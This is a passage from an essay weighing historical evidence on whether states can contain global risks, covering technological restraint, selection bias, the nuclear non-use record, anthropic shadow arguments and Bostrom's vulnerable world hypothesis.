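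These cases are good evidence against the idea that people will inevitably build whatever they can, but weaker evidence about collective action, because a state that gives up a useless weapon sacrifices nothing. Maas finds that cost, technical doubts and bureaucratic rivalry explain many of the decisions, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion mattered in only a few. Some of the explanations are disputable. He writes that electric cars lost their share of the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time may have mattered more.

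Grace and Maas were both writing about artificial intelligence. Grace argued that people worried about advanced AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down too quickly. Maas was more cautious. He found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, and when one institution controlled the work. He thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI, which also lacks many of the features that have made weapons bans possible.

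### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Collecting only success stories produces a list of successes even if success is rare, which can greatly skew the evidence.

An optimist might think that states have a 70 percent chance of containing any given global collective-action problem, and a pessimist might put the chance at 20 percent. If someone picked five problems at random and states had contained all five, the probability of that result would be 17 percent (0.7⁵) on the optimist's view and 0.03 percent (0.2⁵) on the pessimist's. The evidence would favour the optimist by about 525 to 1. If the sample also included five failures, the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1, because each failure is 2.7 times as likely on the pessimist's view.

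Suppose there have been 30 such problems and someone searches them for five successes. The pessimists expect about six successes in 30, so they give the search a 75 percent chance of finding five. The optimists think it is almost certain to find them. Finding five successes therefore favours the optimists by only 1.3 to 1. The last column of the table shows how confident a reader who started with a 10 percent belief in the optimists' view should become.

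| Evidence | Odds in favour of the optimists | Belief in their view, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes in five random cases | 525 to 1 | 98% |
| Five successes in eight random cases | 28 to 1 | 75% |
| Five successes in ten random cases | 4 to 1 | 30% |
| Five successes found by searching 30 cases | 1.3 to 1 | 13% |

Five of the eight cases were successes (ozone, smallpox, population growth and the two nuclear cases) and three were failures (whaling, biological weapons and climate change). But these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and several are famous because they went well, so the true odds are well below 28 to 1.

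Selection can also make the record look worse than it is. Maas argues that people remember frightening new weapons and failed arms control but mostly overlook weapons that were never built. Suppose states contained 70 out of 100 problems. If people remembered all 30 failures but only a quarter of the successes, successes would make up 37 percent of the cases they remembered. It is hard to tell which bias is stronger.

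The best protection against selection bias is to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. Hoffman's team came closer to this by searching for every study that measured a treaty's effects, and found discouraging results outside trade and finance. A list of successes still refutes the claim that success is impossible, and comparing it with a list of failures can help explain success.

### Doubtful counterfactuals

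The calculation assumes that collective action contained the problem in each of the five successes. But fertility would have fallen a long way without population policies, and deterrence accounts for much of the non-use of nuclear weapons. Without these two cases, the record is three successes in six, and the odds in favour of the optimists drop from 28:1 to just over 2:1, even if the cases were a fair sample.

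The failures need the same scrutiny as the successes. If sceptics can discount a success because it might have happened anyway, optimists can argue that a failure, such as the climate agreements, prevented something worse.

How much the doubt matters also depends on the question. Someone predicting whether the next danger will end badly can count every contained problem, including those contained mainly by cheap technology or national self-interest. But deciding whether to pay for diplomacy requires knowing what diplomacy added, so the ozone treaty and the smallpox campaign are more useful here than the other successes, because there is better evidence of what would have happened without them.

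### Problems that are not alike

Every new danger differs from the old ones, so someone determined enough can always find a reason for scepticism about a precedent or a stronger precedent for optimism. This kind of dispute is commonly called "reference class tennis", a term mentioned in *No True Scotland*, another essay by Maas. The essay is about whether ancient societies can teach us anything about modern technology. It argues that none of the usual reasons for excluding them is convincing, and recommends including unusual cases and then deciding how much weight to give each.

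The same approach suits global problems, provided the weight given to a precedent depends on differences that affect what states will do. Ozone deserves less weight as a precedent for climate change because fossil fuels matter much more to the economy than ozone-depleting chemicals did, which makes action more expensive and opposition stronger. It matters much less that one gas destroys ozone and the other traps heat. Cheap solar panels have made the two problems more alike for new power stations, so the precedent deserves more weight there than it did in 1997.

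There is no formula for how much weight to give a case that is similar in three ways and different in two. Naming the important differences before looking at the outcome helps, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss every inconvenient case as an exception.

### What 81 years without nuclear use show

The non-use of nuclear weapons is a single case, but it has lasted a long time, and every year without nuclear use adds some evidence. If the yearly risk of use is p, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − p)⁸¹. That chance falls to 5 percent when

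(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3.6 percent.

By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore fits any yearly risk up to about 3.6 percent. It rules out a yearly risk as high as 10 percent, which would have given the world about one chance in 5,000 of getting this far.

A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After n years without an event, it puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1/(n + 2). With n at 81, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The rule assumes that every possible yearly risk was equally likely before there was any evidence. The estimate also depends on when the count begins. Starting after Nagasaki leaves out 1945, the only year in which anyone used the bomb, and including that year doubles the estimate to 2.4 percent.

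Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption is true. For example, 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. The results are best read as rough averages over the whole period, and they are a poor guide to the risk in 2027 if the world has become more or less dangerous.

Even as an average, the figure is very uncertain. If the yearly risk of nuclear use had been 1 percent, the world would have had a 44 percent chance of reaching 2026 without it. At 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 92 percent. The 81-year record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though that risk is ten times smaller. The record is consistent both with the view that deterrence works well and with the view that the world has been lucky.

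Near misses add limited information. None of the 13 that Chatham House counted led to a nuclear explosion, which is consistent with a chance of disaster of up to 21 percent in each. To narrow that range, researchers have to study how the weapons and warning systems work and who has to approve a launch, rather than count years without a disaster.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

An observer-selection effect is another reason to distrust a good record. If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it, so every civilisation that examines its past finds that it survived.

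Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate it with a giant volcanic eruption. In their model, an eruption happens in a given period with a probability P of 50 percent, and humanity survives it with a probability Q of 10 percent. The chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

If 500 of 1,000 planets like Earth had an eruption and people survived on only 50 of those 500, there would be 550 planets with anyone to study the rocks. People on 50 of them would find traces of an eruption. An estimate based on these 550 planets would put the risk at 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, the three authors conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

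Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for billions of years with more energy than any accelerator can produce, so physicists reasoned that accelerators could not destroy the planet. Ćirković and colleagues object that anyone alive to check would find the Earth intact, however large the risk had been. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already found evidence free of this bias in the ages of planets. If such disasters were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They estimated the risk at less than one in a billion a year.

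For most dangers that governments have contained, the effect would be tiny even if the argument is right. Ozone loss, smallpox or the use of one nuclear weapon would have left plenty of people to record the failure. If humanity had a 95 percent chance of surviving a disaster, the correction in the volcano example would be a factor of 1.03 instead of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed even for disasters that would kill everyone, because survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. People who look back over eleven periods and find one eruption might wonder whether the risk in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. If they take their survival for granted, the single eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, because survivors in a dangerous world have probably had unusually few eruptions. But people are about 280 times as likely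 to survive all eleven periods if the risk is low, and Thomas thinks the mistake is to leave this second effect out. Together, the two effects favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1, exactly as if someone had tossed a coin eleven times and seen one head.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so her evidence has no such bias, and she would conclude from the uneventful record that the risk was low. People on Earth know the same facts, so it would be odd if they had to conclude otherwise merely because they could not have lived to see a different outcome.

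Ord, among others, compares the effect to survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical. Thomas replies that whether this bias arises depends on how the survivors were chosen. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. A researcher who picks ten young people at random and finds that they all live to 100 learns a great deal. Success stories picked in hindsight are like the first group, but the nuclear record is more like the second, because people were already watching it in 1945.

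Thomas has the stronger argument, though it assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances still works when an event affects how many people exist, and some philosophers disagree. Even if Thomas is right, a clean record is no better evidence about a risk than an unbroken run of heads is about a coin. The nuclear record is still consistent with a yearly risk of 3.6 percent.

### Successes that governments must renew

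A small yearly risk becomes large over a century. If the chance of nuclear use is 1 percent a year, the chance of another century without it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. At 3.6 percent a year, that chance falls to less than 3 percent. Laplace's rule, applied to the whole century, gives 45 percent, because it allows for the possibility that the true risk is very low. Under all three estimates, nuclear use within the next century is more likely than not.

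Some successes are less fragile. Governments do not have to eradicate smallpox again or keep persuading couples to have small families. Chemical companies have closed most of their CFC plants and built new ones to make substitutes.

The annual risk of nuclear use can fall even if states have to choose restraint again every year. If it started at 1 percent and halved every 25 years, the chance of another century without nuclear use would be 71 percent, and the chance that nobody ever used a nuclear weapon again would be 69 percent, because almost all the danger would come in the first few generations. Safer warning systems and smaller arsenals could lower the risk in this way, but over the past few years the nuclear powers have mostly moved in the opposite direction.

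### When one failure is enough

Most of the evidence so far comes from problems that left time to correct mistakes, such as the weak first limits on CFCs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology left no time to learn from mistakes.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or unless that civilisation takes extraordinary precautions. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because the plutonium or enriched uranium they need is hard to make. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, the secret would eventually have got out and some of the people who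 learned it would have destroyed cities. He thinks civilisation has avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing mass destruction, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom describes four ways it could happen.

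| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups or individuals can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by causing it | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

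Types 2a and 2b are harsher versions of the problems of nuclear restraint and climate change. Even at the optimists' success rate, states would probably fail to contain every danger in a series of such problems. If they had a 70 percent chance of containing each danger, they would have a 17 percent chance of containing five in a row. With a 95 percent chance of containing each, they would have a 36 percent chance of containing 20 in a row.

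Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, he sees two general remedies, global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on vital matters and policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing mass destruction. Neither is enough alone. His most extreme example of such policing is a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. He calculates that it would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

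Ćirković, a former co-author of Bostrom's, doubts the premise. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he replies that luck is very hard to prove and that the urn is too crude a model of invention. He argues that because engineers build each technology on earlier ones, they could map which lines of research lead somewhere dangerous and avoid those. Bostrom calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković compares this to despairing of car repair because a car has thousands of parts, even though a good mechanic knows where to look.

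The two are closer than this suggests, because Bostrom also wants researchers to avoid particularly dangerous work and to develop protective technologies first. It is harder to know whether anyone can identify the dangerous work in time. In September 1933 Leo Szilard read that the leading nuclear physicist of the day had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard then went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misunderstood one of the ingredients.

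If invention is like drawing balls from an urn, a long run of harmless inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare. But after 10,000 draws without one, Laplace's rule gives only a 50 percent chance that the next 10,000 will also be safe. Inventors who can recognise dangerous research in advance should have better odds, so cases of deliberate restraint are more relevant than the number of safe inventions.

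Another criticism in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their rarity would help if many people had to work together to cause one, but it helps much less if one person is enough, since one in a million of the world's population is still about 8,000 people. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue, but the hypothesis is only about what would happen if it did.

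The proposed remedy may also be dangerous. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims and followers into people who would welcome destruction, so universal surveillance could add to the threat it is supposed to remove. Bostrom acknowledges serious downsides but says almost nothing about them, because he thinks others already understand them well. The ozone treaty and the smallpox campaign needed neither a world government nor universal surveillance, but no single person could have quickly undone the work of either.
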